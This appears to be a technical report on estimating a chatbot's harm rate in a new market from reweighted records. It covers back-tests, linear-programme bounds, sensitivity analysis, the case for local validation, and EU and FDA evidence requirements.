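van Leeuwen, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *Instability of the AUROC of Clinical Prediction Models*, found that a clinical model's AUC typically varies by about 0.05 between settings. Testing the model in more places gives a better estimate of its average AUC but doesn't reduce this variation. If 0.05 is the standard deviation, the AUC in a new setting is uncertain by about ±0.1, however many earlier tests there are.

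The same distinction applies to the errors that remain after weighting. Suppose k back-tests have a mean error of ē and a standard deviation of s. Then the 95% intervals are

average error over all such markets: ē ± t × s / √k

error in one new market: ē ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

where t is the usual multiplier for k − 1 degrees of freedom, or about 2 when k is large. As k grows, the first interval shrinks to nothing, while the second never gets much narrower than ±2s. A developer who is about to enter one market needs the second.

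### A back-test for the developer

A developer whose model already serves several markets can run back-tests on its own records:

1. Fix the model version, the definition of harm, the figures to match and the weighting method before computing any estimates.
2. Leave out one market. If some of its users also appear in other markets, remove their records there too.
3. Collect the same figures for this market as for the new one, and weight the remaining records to match them.
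4. Compare the weighted harm rate and the unweighted rate with the market's actual rate.
5. Repeat this for every market.

The third step is worth doing twice, first with shares computed from the market's own sessions and then with figures from the kind of source the developer will use for the new market, such as a census. The first run tests the weighting alone, while the second also includes errors from rounding, old tables and counting residents instead of sessions. If only the second run gives large errors, the developer needs to find better figures rather than change the method.

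Here is an invented result for a developer with eight markets and 4,000 labelled sessions in each. Each error is the estimated rate minus the actual rate, in percentage points.

| Market left out | Actual rate | Unweighted rate elsewhere | Error | Weighted estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1% | 2.9% | +0.8 | 2.3% | +0.2 |
| 2 | 2.6% | 2.8% | +0.2 | 2.5% | −0.1 |
| 3 | 3.4% | 2.7% | −0.7 | 3.1% | −0.3 |
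| 4 | 1.8% | 2.9% | +1.1 | 2.2% | +0.4 |
| 5 | 4.2% | 2.6% | −1.6 | 3.3% | −0.9 |
| 6 | 2.9% | 2.8% | −0.1 | 3.0% | +0.1 |
| 7 | 3.1% | 2.8% | −0.3 | 2.6% | −0.5 |
| 8 | 2.3% | 2.9% | +0.6 | 2.6% | +0.3 |

Weighting cuts the average miss from 0.7 points to 0.35. The weighted estimates are 0.1 points too low on average, and the 95% interval for that average error runs from −0.5 to +0.3.

Suppose the weighted estimate for a ninth market is 4.1%. The errors have a standard deviation of 0.44 points, so the interval for a single market's error is −1.2 to +1.0 points. That puts the ninth market's true rate between 3.1% and 5.3%, and the developer can't rule out a rate above the 5% limit. About a third of the variance in these errors is sampling error in the eight actual rates. Subtracting it narrows the interval for the true rate to roughly 3.3% to 5.1%.

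These intervals also don't account for a pattern in the table. The method tends to overestimate low rates and underestimate high ones, as it would if the weights corrected for only part of the difference between markets. A straight line fitted to the errors and estimates predicts a true rate of about 5.3% for the ninth market. Eight points are very weak evidence for a line, and this one extends well beyond the highest estimate in the table, 3.3%. The need to extrapolate is itself a problem, because the developer has never tested the method on a market with an estimate as high as the ninth's.

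A cruder argument doesn't depend on how the errors are distributed. If the ninth market were a random draw from the same pool as the other eight, it would have a one-in-nine chance of producing the worst underestimate so far. The developer would need 19 existing markets to bring that chance down to 5%. Alpers and Westphal warn that many validation projects won't have large or varied enough data to make useful predictions about new settings, and most developers are probably in that position. Markets are also not random draws, because companies tend to start with countries that resemble their home market. The next market may therefore differ more from the existing ones than they differ from each other.

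A developer can investigate a failed back-test because it has all the records for the market it left out. *Rethinking external validation for the target population* recommends splitting the target population into records that resemble the source data and records that don't. In its study of Dutch heart-valve patients, acceptable overall performance sometimes hid poor performance in particular groups. If sessions that resemble the source data have an unexpected harm rate, the covariate shift assumption has probably failed. If only the other sessions do, the source data probably doesn't cover them well enough.

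In the constructed example, this could be as simple as comparing the same cell in different markets. Suppose older non-native speakers had a 10% harm rate in one market and 6% in another, with 400 such sessions in each. The difference would be about twice its standard error, which is fairly good evidence against the covariate shift assumption.

A developer with only one market can split its records by region, period or type of user, much as El-Hay and Yanover split their colitis patients. This is an easier test than predicting rates in a new country, because both parts have the same reviewers and the same version of the product. A developer who uses back-tests to choose between methods should leave at least one market out of the comparison, because the chosen method's errors will look smaller than they are in the markets used to choose it.

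### Holding back known figures

Back-tests only use markets where the model already operates. To check the weights in the new market, the analyst can leave some of that market's known population statistics out of the matching, then see whether the weighted sample reproduces them. The spare equations in the specification test by Sheng and colleagues serve a similar purpose, but this check doesn't require a membership model.

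For example, suppose a local partner reports that 30% of sessions in the new market are about health. The analyst matches age and language, and finds that health makes up 18% of the weighted source sample. If health sessions have a harm rate 5 points higher than other sessions from the same kind of user, correcting the 12-point shortfall would add about 0.12 × 5 = 0.6 points to the estimate. In the constructed example, that would raise the estimate from 4.08% to about 4.7%.

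A close match is weaker evidence than a clear mismatch. The weights can easily reproduce a figure that hardly differs between the two markets, and it doesn't matter much whether they reproduce one unrelated to harm. The best figures to hold back therefore differ clearly between the markets and are related to harm, which also makes them the most useful to match. After the check, the analyst should match all the figures and report the estimate with and without the held-back ones. With five figures, the analyst can hold back each in turn and list the gaps.

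The earlier back-tests can show whether such gaps are a useful warning. For each market it leaves out, the developer knows figures that it didn't use to set the weights, including the overlap between age and language. It can check whether the harm rate estimates had the largest errors in the markets where the weights got this overlap most wrong. If so, a large gap in the new market is a good reason to distrust the estimate.

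## Bounding what the figures leave open

Back-tests and held-back figures can show that an estimate is off, but they can't supply a figure that nobody has published. In the constructed example, raking implies that 26.4% of sessions in the new market have both attributes, but the two published shares are equally consistent with an overlap of zero or 50%. The analyst can calculate the harm rate for every overlap the shares allow and report the lowest and highest results. This gives the identified range, which contains every harm rate compatible with the known figures and the stated assumptions.

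### The linear programme

Under covariate shift, each cell has the same harm rate r(x) in both markets, so the only unknowns are the cells' shares in the new market, p(x). The upper end of the range is the solution to

maximise Σ p(x) r(x) subject to p(x) ≥ 0, Σ p(x) = 1 and Σ p(x) Φ(x) = m

and the lower end comes from minimising the same sum. Everything here is linear in p(x), so ordinary software solves it quickly even with thousands of cells. Cortes-Gomez, Dulce and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Inference Under Constrained Selection Bias*, set up the same problem in terms of density ratios. They prove that the range contains the true value and is tight, so nobody can narrow it without more information or another assumption.

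In the example, let t be the share of sessions from users who are both over 60 and non-native speakers. Then a share of 0.5 − t comes from native speakers over 60, 0.5 − t from younger non-native speakers, and t from younger native speakers. No share can be negative, so t lies between 0 and 0.5, and the harm rate, 2.5% + 6% × t as before, lies between 2.5% and 5.5%. The rate is lowest if all the over-60s are native speakers and highest if none of them are.

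If the two shares are a and b, the overlap is at least a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and at most the smaller of a and b. In the market where both shares are 80%, these bounds give a maximum of 8.2%, in addition to the earlier minimum of 7.0%.

A reviewer can check the upper end without solving a linear program, by using a formula that is linear in A and B and at least as high as the harm rate in every cell. For example, 1% + 4% × A + 5% × B gives 1%, 5%, 6% and 10% in the four cells, where the actual rates are 1%, 2%, 3% and 10%. Its average in the new market depends only on the two known shares and is 1% + 2% + 2.5% = 5.5%, so the true rate can't be higher. The lowest average that any such formula can give always equals the upper end. This follows from the duality theorem of linear programming, which *Partial identification via conditional linear programs* (2025) uses for a general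 class of bounds. For the lower end, 1% + 1% × A + 2% × B never exceeds the cell rates and averages 2.5%, so the true rate can't be lower.

If harm is linear in the matched functions, the same formula gives the upper and lower bounds, so the range shrinks to a point. If the source sample lacks a cell, the analyst must allow for any rate from 0% to 100% in that cell. Without the 100 sessions that have both attributes, the range runs from 0.5% to 50.5%, whereas weighting the other 900 gave an estimate of only 2.5%.

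### Adding sampling error, and one more figure

The cell rates are also estimates. At an overlap of 50%, the 100 sessions with both attributes carry half of the weight, and the standard error rises to 1.52 points. The one-sided 95% upper limit is then 5.5% + 1.645 × 1.52% = 8.0%. The Fay–Feuer method is safer with so few harmful sessions, and it gives a limit of about 9.0%.

The same calculation at the lower end gives 1.2%. The interval between these one-sided limits contains the true rate about 95% of the time, because a single rate can't be near both ends of a wide range. An interval meant to contain the whole range has to be wider. Tudball, Zhao and colleagues (2019) draw the same distinction in *An Interval Estimation Approach to Sample Selection Bias*.

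| What the developer knows about the overlap | Harm rate | One-sided 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.5% to 5.5% | 8.0% |
| At most a third | 2.5% to 4.5% | 6.2% |
| Exactly 40% | 4.9% | 6.9% |
| Exactly 25% | 4.0% | 5.4% |

Unlimited labelling would lower the upper limit in the first row from 8.0% to 5.5% but no further, because more labels can't replace the missing overlap figure. Adding that figure reduces the range to a single number, but the sampling error from having only 25 harmful sessions remains.

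Some figures narrow the range much more than others. In the earlier example with four ages, knowing only the mean age leaves any harm rate from 1% to 5% possible, while knowing the share of users over 60 determines the rate exactly.

Cortes-Gomez and colleagues tested this on US census data. They drew biased samples in which citizenship and veteran status affected who was included, then bounded an employment rate for women. The ranges contained the true value and narrowed as they added population figures on race and income. When they also specified which variables drove the selection, the range was often close to a single number. A developer rarely knows which variables drive selection in a market, but may be able to rule some out.

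With many cells, the worst case becomes unrealistic. A linear programme with K published figures always has a solution that uses at most K + 1 cells. With ten figures and 1,000 cells, the worst-case market therefore consists of at most eleven kinds of user. The analyst can limit each cell's share to, say, three times its share under raking, which is another linear constraint. The analyst then has to justify that limit, because the published figures don't imply it.

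### Keeping the outcome out of the weights

The programme sets a share for each cell, not a weight for each session. If it could weight sessions individually, it could put half the weight on the 5 harmful sessions with neither attribute and half on the 10 harmful sessions with both. Both published shares would still be exactly 50%, but the harm rate would be 100%. Minimising the harm rate in the same way would give 0%. Under covariate shift, the density ratio depends only on x, so harmful and harmless sessions in the same cell must have equal weights, which rules out both answers.

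Cortes-Gomez and colleagues let their weights depend on the outcome because the outcome may affect who appears in the COVID-19 medical claims they studied. People with poor access to care may seek it only when they are seriously ill. The researchers added official counts of hospitalisations in each racial group to get useful bounds. Before launch, a developer has no such outcome figures to constrain the weights.

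An analyst can break the rule by accident if x includes exact age and session length. Hardly any two sessions then have the same x, so giving each x its own weight gives each session its own weight, and the programme will put extra weight on the 25 harmful sessions. The analyst can avoid this by first estimating r(x) with a model that smooths over similar sessions, then maximising the average of the estimated rates instead of the average of the labels.

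In *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024) use one part of the data to predict the loss from chosen attributes, then another to find the worst case, correcting for errors in the prediction. They describe including the outcome among the attributes as the most conservative choice.

The choice of smoothing model also affects the upper end of the range. If the model has no interaction between age and language, it will underestimate the rate for older non-native speakers, and the upper end will be too low. If it is too flexible, the programme will give more weight to cells whose rates are high by chance, making the upper end too high. Tudball and colleagues note that their estimated ranges tend to be too wide in small samples for a similar reason.

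### When harm rates change as well

The range so far allows for unknown shares but not for changed harm rates. The simplest way to relax the covariate shift assumption is to let the harm rate at given covariates be up to Γ times higher in the target than in the source. Every cell's rate can then rise by a factor of Γ, so the upper bound rises by the same factor.

The raking estimate of 4.08% reaches the 5% limit at Γ = 5 / 4.08, or about 1.22. If only the rate for older non-native speakers changed, it would have to rise from 10% to about 13.5% to reach the limit. If the overlap is 40%, Γ = 1.02 is enough to reach it. If the overlap is unknown, the upper end of the estimated range is already above the limit at Γ = 1 and is 6.7% at Γ = 1.22.

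Nie, Imbens and Wager (2021), in *Covariate Balancing Sensitivity Analysis for Extrapolating Randomized Trials across Locations*, give Γ a more specific meaning. They suppose that some unrecorded factor, such as what people ask a chatbot about, affects the outcome. Among people with the same covariates, any value of that factor can be up to Γ times more or less common in the new place. For a rare harm, this gives almost the same bound as before, because a cell's rate could rise only Γ-fold even if the factor determined exactly which sessions turned harmful.

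The method multiplies each calibration weight by a number z between 1/Γ and Γ, and uses a linear programme to find the z values that give the highest or lowest result. The new weights must still reproduce the target population's averages. The method needs no other data about that population, so published figures are enough.

The matching constraint lowers the upper bound on the harm rate. At Γ = 1.22, the bound without it is 6.0%, which comes from raising the weights of harmful sessions, lowering all the others and dividing by the new total. Requiring the weights to keep an average of 1 reduces the bound to 5.0%.

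Nie and colleagues tried the method on a Californian welfare-to-work programme with separate randomised trials in Los Angeles and Riverside. They used each county's trial to bound the programme's effect on income in the other. Matching the covariates noticeably narrowed the bounds. The bounds contained the measured effect once Γ was large enough.

The paper also has a second factor, M, for errors in the weighting model. In the example, M would have to be about 2.4 to allow for an overlap of 40%, and the upper bound would be 9.6%. Bounding the overlap directly gives a much tighter upper bound of 5.5%, whatever the overlap.

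*Domain Adaptation with Target Information via Doubly-Anchored Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) likewise keeps a separate term in its bound for differences between source and target outcomes at the same covariate values. Nobody has observed the target outcomes, so better covariate data can't reveal how large that term is.

### Other ways to define the worst case

Distributionally robust evaluation looks for the worst population within a fixed distance of the source. With the chi-square distance, the problem is

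maximise E_source[ω(x) r(x)] subject to ω(x) ≥ 0, E_source[ω(x)] = 1 and E_source[(ω(x) − 1)²] ≤ ρ

where ω(x) is the weight and ρ sets the size of the "ball" of allowed populations. As long as no weight reaches zero, the answer is the source rate plus √ρ times the standard deviation of r(x). That standard deviation is 2.62 points in the example. The method needs no target data, but somebody has to choose ρ. The published shares allow markets with ρ as large as 2, which gives an upper bound of 2.5% + 1.41 × 2.62% = 6.2%.

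Cortes-Gomez and colleagues found that their moment-based ranges were never worse than those from a ball chosen this way. In most of their tests, the ranges were even narrower than those from a ball with the true distance as its radius. But if the true overlap is 40%, the true distance is 1.02 and the ball gives 5.1%, slightly below the 5.5% from the moments. The two kinds of constraint can also be combined.

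Many versions of this method allow the weights to depend on the outcome. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Set-Input Optimization-Valued Objectives* (2026) describes such weights as an adversarial reweighting, chosen after observing the losses. With such weights, a ball of size 1.02 would give an upper bound of 18% in the example. *Welfare at Risk* (2025) avoids outcome-dependent weights by applying the ball only to the distribution of covariates.

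Li and colleagues instead calculate a model's worst average loss on any subpopulation that makes up at least a share α of the source. This is the average loss over the fraction α of cases with the highest expected loss. In the example, the worst 20% consists of all the sessions with both attributes and an equal number with only B, so the harm rate is 6.5%. The rate falls to 5% when α reaches one third. Li and colleagues use the share at which the worst-case loss becomes acceptable as a certificate of robustness, since every larger subpopulation also has an acceptable loss.

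To apply the certificate to a new market, the developer has to know that no kind of session is more than 1/α times as common there as in the source. With an overlap of 50%, sessions with both attributes would be five times as common, so the certificate for an α of one third isn't enough. The developer needs the certificate for an α of 20%, which gives a bound of 6.5%.

Li and colleagues applied their measure to models that predict doses of the blood thinner warfarin for 4,788 patients. For the worst 5%, the loss was up to six times the average. In a second test, they compared satellite-image classifiers that were about equally accurate on images from before 2013. Without using any later images, the measure helped identify a model that was 56% accurate on images from 2016 to 2018, compared with 51–53% for the others. The measure can therefore help a developer choose between models even when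 nothing is known about the next market.

*Evaluating Model Robustness and Stability to Dataset Shift* (2020) describes a variant that changes the distribution of one variable given another and leaves the rest fixed. A developer could use it to vary the share of non-native speakers within each age group without changing the age mix.

*A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (Liu, Wang and Altman, 2026) requires more information about the target. For some of the variables that determine who enters the source data, its method needs the joint distribution in the target, and for the rest it needs only means and variances. The bound weights the source data by the variables with a known joint distribution and assumes the worst case for the others. If age were the known variable in the example, each age group would get the harm rate of its worse language group,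 so the bound would be 0.5 × 3% + 0.5 × 10% = 6.5%. The method uses the means and variances only to work out which variables matter, so the fact that only half of sessions come from non-native speakers doesn't lower the bound.

Liu and colleagues tested the bound on simulated selection from a US health database, where they knew the true loss. The bound was at or above the true loss in 97% of tasks, compared with 79% for raking and 74% for entropy balancing. The comparison is a little unfair because raking produces an estimate, and a good estimate should fall below the true loss about half the time. Still, the results show why a calibration estimate should not be read as an upper limit.

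| Method | Extra input | Are moments enough? | Upper bound in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programme over cell shares | None | Yes | 5.5% |
| Chi-square ball | Size of the ball, ρ | Only if they limit ρ | 6.2% at ρ = 2 |
| Worst subpopulation (Li and colleagues) | Smallest share, α | Only if they limit α | 6.5% at α = 20% |
| Partly known selection (Liu and colleagues) | Joint target data on some variables | Only if one known variable is enough | 6.5% |
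| Sensitivity model (Nie and colleagues) | Γ | Yes, for a given Γ | 5.0% at Γ = 1.22, with raking weights |

The first four rows assume covariate shift. The last row drops that assumption but takes the overlap from raking, so its smaller number doesn't make it a tighter bound.

Related methods assume limits on each person's chance of entering the sample. *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap* (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017) shows how to compute confidence intervals efficiently under such limits. *Shape-constrained partial identification of a population mean* (Miratrix, Wager and Zubizarreta, 2017) narrows the range by assuming a shape for the outcome's distribution, such as symmetry. Such assumptions make sense for the school test scores in that paper but don't help with a yes/no harm.

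### Setting Γ from existing markets

Nie and colleagues suggest reporting bounds for a wide range of Γ and asking experts which values are realistic. A developer with several markets can do better by using back-tests to choose Γ. In the invented results for eight markets, the actual rate divided by the weighted estimate ranged from 0.82 to 1.27, and in one market it exceeded the critical value of 1.22. Setting Γ to 1.27 raises the raking estimate from 4.08% to 5.2%.

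Those ratios include errors in the implied overlap as well as changes in harm rates, so using them together with the worst-case overlap would count the overlap error twice. The developer has full records for its existing markets, so it can weight the other markets to the true cell shares of the market it left out. The remaining ratio then reflects changed harm rates and sampling error.

An actual harm rate of 3%, measured from 4,000 sessions, has a standard error of about 9% of its value. Even if harm rates never changed, sampling error alone would typically make the largest of eight ratios about 1.13. The largest ratio for a single cell would be higher, because cells contain far fewer harmful sessions.

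Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, looked for a more general rule in 680 psychology studies, in which 65 sites repeated the same experiments. They predicted the result at each site from the result at another. Even after adjusting for covariates such as age, gender and education, their 95% prediction intervals contained the predicted site's actual result less than 95% of the time. They also cite an analysis of welfare-to-work experiments in which covariates explained less than 10% of the differences between sites.

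However, the size of the unexplained change was fairly predictable. Jin and colleagues measured it in standard deviations of the outcome that the covariates didn't explain. They measured covariate shift as

√[average over covariates of (target mean − source mean)² / source variance]

which requires only the target means. The unexplained change was usually no larger than this number. Intervals based on that pattern were reliable and much shorter than worst-case intervals, which were also reliable but too wide to be practical.

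For a rare harm, the rule gives a very loose bound. In the example, the covariate shift is 0.44 and the unexplained standard deviation of the harm label is 15.4 points. Their product is 6.7 points, which would allow a harm rate as high as 10.8%, or a Γ of about 2.6. A developer could instead use data from its own markets to calculate how large the unexplained change has been relative to the covariate shift.

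Jin and colleagues also warn that the pattern depends on sites trying to run the same study, with many small accidental differences between them. They wouldn't expect it to hold if one study recruited students and the next recruited middle-aged people. A launch in a similar country fits their setting reasonably well, but a launch through a hospital group after years of selling to consumers does not.

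### The objection that wide ranges are useless

A developer with a limit of 5% may find a range of 2.5% to 5.5%, or up to 8.0% with sampling error, too wide to be useful, but ranges can be much wider. Tudball and colleagues estimated how staying in school until 16 affected the chance of earning over £31,000, using data from UK Biobank, a large health study whose volunteers are not typical of the population. When they allowed some people to be up to 100 times more likely to take part than others, the estimated effect ranged from −1.509 to 2.694. That range excluded no possible effect, because a change in probability must lie between −1 and 1.

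They then added the study's response rate of 5.5%, the share of men in the population, and assumptions about whether education, income, exercise and sex made people more or less likely to volunteer. The range narrowed to 0.176 to 0.27. Its 95% confidence interval was still wide, from 0.003 to 0.456, but no longer included zero. Part of the improvement came from assumptions that other researchers could dispute, which the paper states openly. A single weighted estimate would have relied on stronger assumptions and shown no range.

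Sometimes the range alone is enough to show whether the rate is above the limit. In the market where both shares are 80%, even the lowest possible rate, 7.0%, is above the limit, though this doesn't account for sampling error.

When the range includes the limit, the analyst can work out what would have to be true for the model to fail. In the example, the harm rate exceeds 5% only if the overlap exceeds 41.7%. Above that level, the odds of being a non-native speaker would be more than 25 times as high for over-60s as for younger users, compared with 1.25 times in the source sample. A demographer could probably rule that out for most countries. A local partner unwilling to release the exact overlap might still confirm that it is below a third, which would lower the upper end of the range from 5.5% to 4.5%.

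## Deciding whether the result can certify a model for the market

### What a certificate would claim

Certification here means a claim that the harm rate is below a limit, at a stated confidence, on assumptions a reviewer can check. The analyst computes an upper bound with a method that, if the assumptions hold, gives a value at or above the true rate at least 95% of the time. The model passes if this bound is below the limit of 5%, so in a market where the true rate is 5% or more, it has at most a 5% chance of passing. This guarantee applies to each market separately, so a developer who tests 20 markets with true rates exactly at the limit should expect the model to pass in about one of them.

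The model in the constructed example fails. Even if raking estimates the overlap between age and language correctly, the upper limit is 4.08% + 1.645 × 0.88% = 5.5%. If the overlap can take any value the two shares allow, the upper limit is 8.0%. Both limits assume that harm rates within each cell are the same in the new market, and the confidence level holds only if they are.

### What can test each assumption

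| Assumption | Evidence that can test it | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers apply the harm guide consistently | Source data | Two reviewers label the same sessions separately |
| Reviewers in the new market share that standard | Source data | They relabel some source sessions |
| The launch version errs as often as the recorded one | Source data | Rerun stored prompts and label the replies |
| The source sample includes every published group | Target moments | Look for groups with a target share but no records |
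| The weights get unmatched figures right | Target moments | Hold some figures back |
| The overlap is in a stated range | Target moments | Obtain the cross-tabulation |
| Harm rates at given covariates are the same | Target outcomes | Label local sessions in each cell |
| The new market has no new kinds of harm | Target outcomes | Read local sessions without a fixed list of harms |

A developer can complete the first six rows before launch. The last two need labelled outcomes from the new market, because back-tests on existing markets can only show how often such assumptions held elsewhere. A weighted estimate alone therefore can't meet the definition of certification. It can support a conditional claim that states the upper limit and the untested assumptions.

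Nobody can check the covariate shift assumption without local outcomes. Other certificates extrapolate too, since a random sample of local sessions from March doesn't prove anything about June, but a reviewer can repeat that sample in June. A better argument for accepting the result is that a wide margin can make up for an untested assumption. If the upper limit were 1%, every cell's harm rate would have to rise fivefold before the market reached 5%. For a mild harm, a reviewer could reasonably let the model launch with that margin, as long as the developer then measured the local rate.

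### Decisions that don't need a certificate

Weighted estimates are useful for early warning. In the market where each attribute covers 80% of sessions, the lowest rate consistent with the shares is 7.0%, so the developer has good reason to fix the model before paying for a local trial.

They are also useful for choosing between models. Suppose a second model has harm rates of 1.4%, 2.5%, 3% and 6% in the four cells (neither, A only, B only and both). Its source rate is 2.4%, almost the same as the first model's 2.5%. Raking gives 3.25% for the second model in the new market and 4.08% for the first. The comparison is also less sensitive to the missing overlap than either estimate is. If t is the overlap, the rates are

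first model: 2.5% + 6% × t

second model: 2.75% + 1.9% × t

so the second model is better whenever the overlap is above about 6%. Its rate can't exceed 3.7%, whatever the overlap. With 1,000 source sessions, sampling error takes its upper limit to 5.7%, but about 2,400 sessions with the same cell rates would bring that down to 5.0%. Changing the model may therefore do more for the developer than finding the missing figure. (The two models differ by only four harmful sessions in the cell with both attributes, so the developer should label more of those before switching.)

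A developer with ten possible markets and the budget to test two can use weighted estimates to decide where to test first. A mistake in the ranking wastes some time, but nobody launches a model based on it. The markets with the widest identified ranges are also good candidates for early testing, because the developer will learn the most from a local sample there.

### What weighting leaves behind

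The case against relying on weighted estimates is that they describe old sessions, and people may use the same product differently in a new country. If the country has few doctors, for example, users of every age may ask a chatbot about symptoms that people elsewhere would take to a clinic. The developer can weight the old sessions to match the new country's share of health questions if somebody publishes that figure, but the health questions there may still be more serious.

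Local practice affects how often an error becomes a harm. A pharmacist who checks every prescription will catch a wrong dose that would reach the patient in a market without that check. The model's output is identical in both markets, so reweighting the outputs cannot show the difference.

Harms that arise only in the new market are the hardest case. For example, a model might give the wrong emergency number, or misread a brand name that refers to a different medicine in the new country. The upper limits for harms with no observed cases don't apply to errors that couldn't have occurred in the source sample.

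### The argument for local validation

Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) argue in *All models are local* that hospitals should stop treating a successful test on outside data as proof that a model is safe. They propose recurring local validation, which means testing the model at each site before its use there and regularly afterward.

Their main example is a model that the US medical records company Epic built to predict sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. Epic reported an AUC of 0.73 to 0.83, based on three health systems. Later studies found 0.60 to 0.64. The company then announced that it would fit the new version to each site's own patients.

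Youssef and colleagues also consider whether a model can go straight into use if it has done well in a sufficiently similar population. They object that there is no validated measure of similarity, and that two hospitals with similar patients can have very different procedures and equipment. This applies to calibration weighting too, because weights can make the patients similar but don't change the procedures. Youssef, Pencina and colleagues add, in a shorter version of the argument titled *External validation of AI models in health should be replaced*, that different teams act differently on the same recommendation, so only local data can show whether a model helps.

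Their proposed test starts with a site's historical records. The model then runs in "silent mode", where the hospital saves its predictions and compares them with what happens to patients. They note that even a small amount of local data can help adapt a model. In one case, researchers adapted a general model of patient deterioration to COVID-19 using data from the first few weeks of the pandemic.

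This argument rests on examples rather than an experiment comparing hospitals that do and don't validate locally. A small site may also see too few bad outcomes to measure their rate. Silent mode works less well for a chatbot than for a model that makes one prediction per patient, because users can't reply to chatbot answers they don't see. These problems are reasons to plan the local test carefully, but they don't make an estimate from another population more reliable. A weighted estimate can help with the planning by showing which groups need the most sessions.

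The evidence on differences between sites supports local testing. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (Rockenschaub, Akay and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 572 studies of models that predict when intensive-care patients will deteriorate. Only 84 had tested their model at a new hospital. At the new hospitals, the AUC was 0.037 lower on average. It fell by more than 0.05 in 49.5% of cases and rose by more than 0.05 in 5.5%. The changes ranged from a fall of 0.391 to a rise of 0.140.

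Part of the average fall probably comes from overfitting, where a model learns peculiarities of its training data. A developer whose source sample contains no training data should see a smaller fall. The spread is more worrying because it was much larger than chance would explain. Five sixths of the 84 studies used one or both of two American datasets, so the review may not reflect the variation between countries. Harm rates could also vary more or less than AUC.

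Few models have been tested in enough settings to estimate how much their performance varies. Van Leeuwen and colleagues examined 469 clinical models, most of which had only one or two outside validations. They suggest using the typical variation across all the models to get a realistic range for each one, and still advise testing a model in the setting where it will be used. There doesn't appear to be a similar registry for chatbots, so a developer who has tested in only two markets has no estimate of typical variation to use.

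### What rules and standards require

A statistical certificate does not amount to legal certification, and the main European rules on evidence for the intended population don't apply yet. The European Commission's *Article 10* page gives the EU AI Act's data requirements for high-risk systems, as amended in July 2026. Test data must be "sufficiently representative" for the system's purpose and have appropriate statistical properties for the people the system will serve. The data must also take account of the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting, as far as the purpose requires. Developers may meet the standard by combining datasets.

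Article 10 does not mention weighting or rule it out. A developer could argue that weights give the test data the right statistical properties, but it would be harder to argue that they account for the behavioural setting, because weighted records still show how people behaved in the old market. The article also requires developers to state their assumptions and identify gaps in their data. A weighting analysis is well suited to this because it shows which groups the source sample lacks.

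Under the European Commission's *Article 42*, a system trained and tested on data "reflecting" its intended setting is presumed to meet the requirement about settings. Data from a local partner would fit this wording much better than reweighted foreign records. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires providers to declare accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use but doesn't specify the population, so two providers could declare the same accuracy for quite different groups of users.

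According to the amending regulation on EUR-Lex, these requirements apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by the laws listed in Annex I. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt unless their design changes significantly. An ordinary chat assistant may not count as high-risk. The regulation also gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for monitoring systems after launch.

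Technical standards could settle whether weighted evidence counts toward certification, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, lists only one published standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. The European standards bodies missed the April and August 2025 deadlines for the full set.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, makes nonbinding recommendations. MedTech Dive quotes the draft's advice that validation data should sufficiently represent "the intended use (target) population". *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising the draft is a priority for the fiscal year that began in October.

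The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which is final, covers changes to an AI device that a manufacturer plans in advance, so a manufacturer that expects to retune its model after local tests would need to consider it. In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices (FDA, 2026), which asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards.

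NIST doesn't approve products, but its paper *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) shows how to state a claim precisely. It separates benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Generalized accuracy has wider intervals because the benchmark's questions are only a sample. A harm rate for a new market is even further from what the benchmark measures, because users there may ask a different mix of questions. NIST advises evaluators to define the quantity they are measuring and disclose their assumptions, and they can do both with a weighted estimate.

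No regulator or standards body appears to have said that it accepts reweighted records in place of data from the intended population. A developer can include a weighted estimate in a submission as supporting analysis, but should ask the regulator before relying on it for anything more.

### What to do when the estimate falls short

| Next step | What it can settle | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
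| A better cross-tabulation | The overlap between groups | Changed harm rates and new harms |
| A partner runs the model and returns counts | The harm rate on the partner's records | Differences between its customers and the product's users |
| A staged launch | The harm rate among early users | Whether later users resemble them |
| A labelled random sample of live sessions | The overall rate in the sampling period | Very rare harms and later changes |

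The cross-tabulation is usually the cheapest option, so the developer should ask for it first. If the overlap is 25%, the estimate is 4.0% and the upper limit is 5.4%. Labelling about 175 more source sessions with both attributes would lower the limit to 5.0%, if their harm rate stayed at 10%. If the overlap is 40%, the estimate is 4.9%, and the developer would need about 400,000 source sessions to get the upper limit below 5%, so it is better to improve the model. Either way, the result depends on the covariate shift assumption.

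A local partner can test that assumption without releasing any records. For example, a phone company could run the model on past customer requests, label the replies using the developer's harm guide, and return the number of sessions and harmful sessions in each of the four cells. Those eight numbers would give both the overlap and the local harm rates. The partner should draw the requests at random, and may have to merge cells with small counts to protect privacy. This method works best for single questions, as does any rerun of stored prompts.

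A staged launch lets the developer observe full conversations, but it exposes people to the harm. At a rate of 4.08%, 1,260 sessions would include about 51 harmful ones. For serious harms, such as wrong drug doses, the developer should therefore use a partner's stored requests or have a person check each reply before it is sent. Early users may also differ from later ones, so the developer should repeat the measurement as the launch expands.

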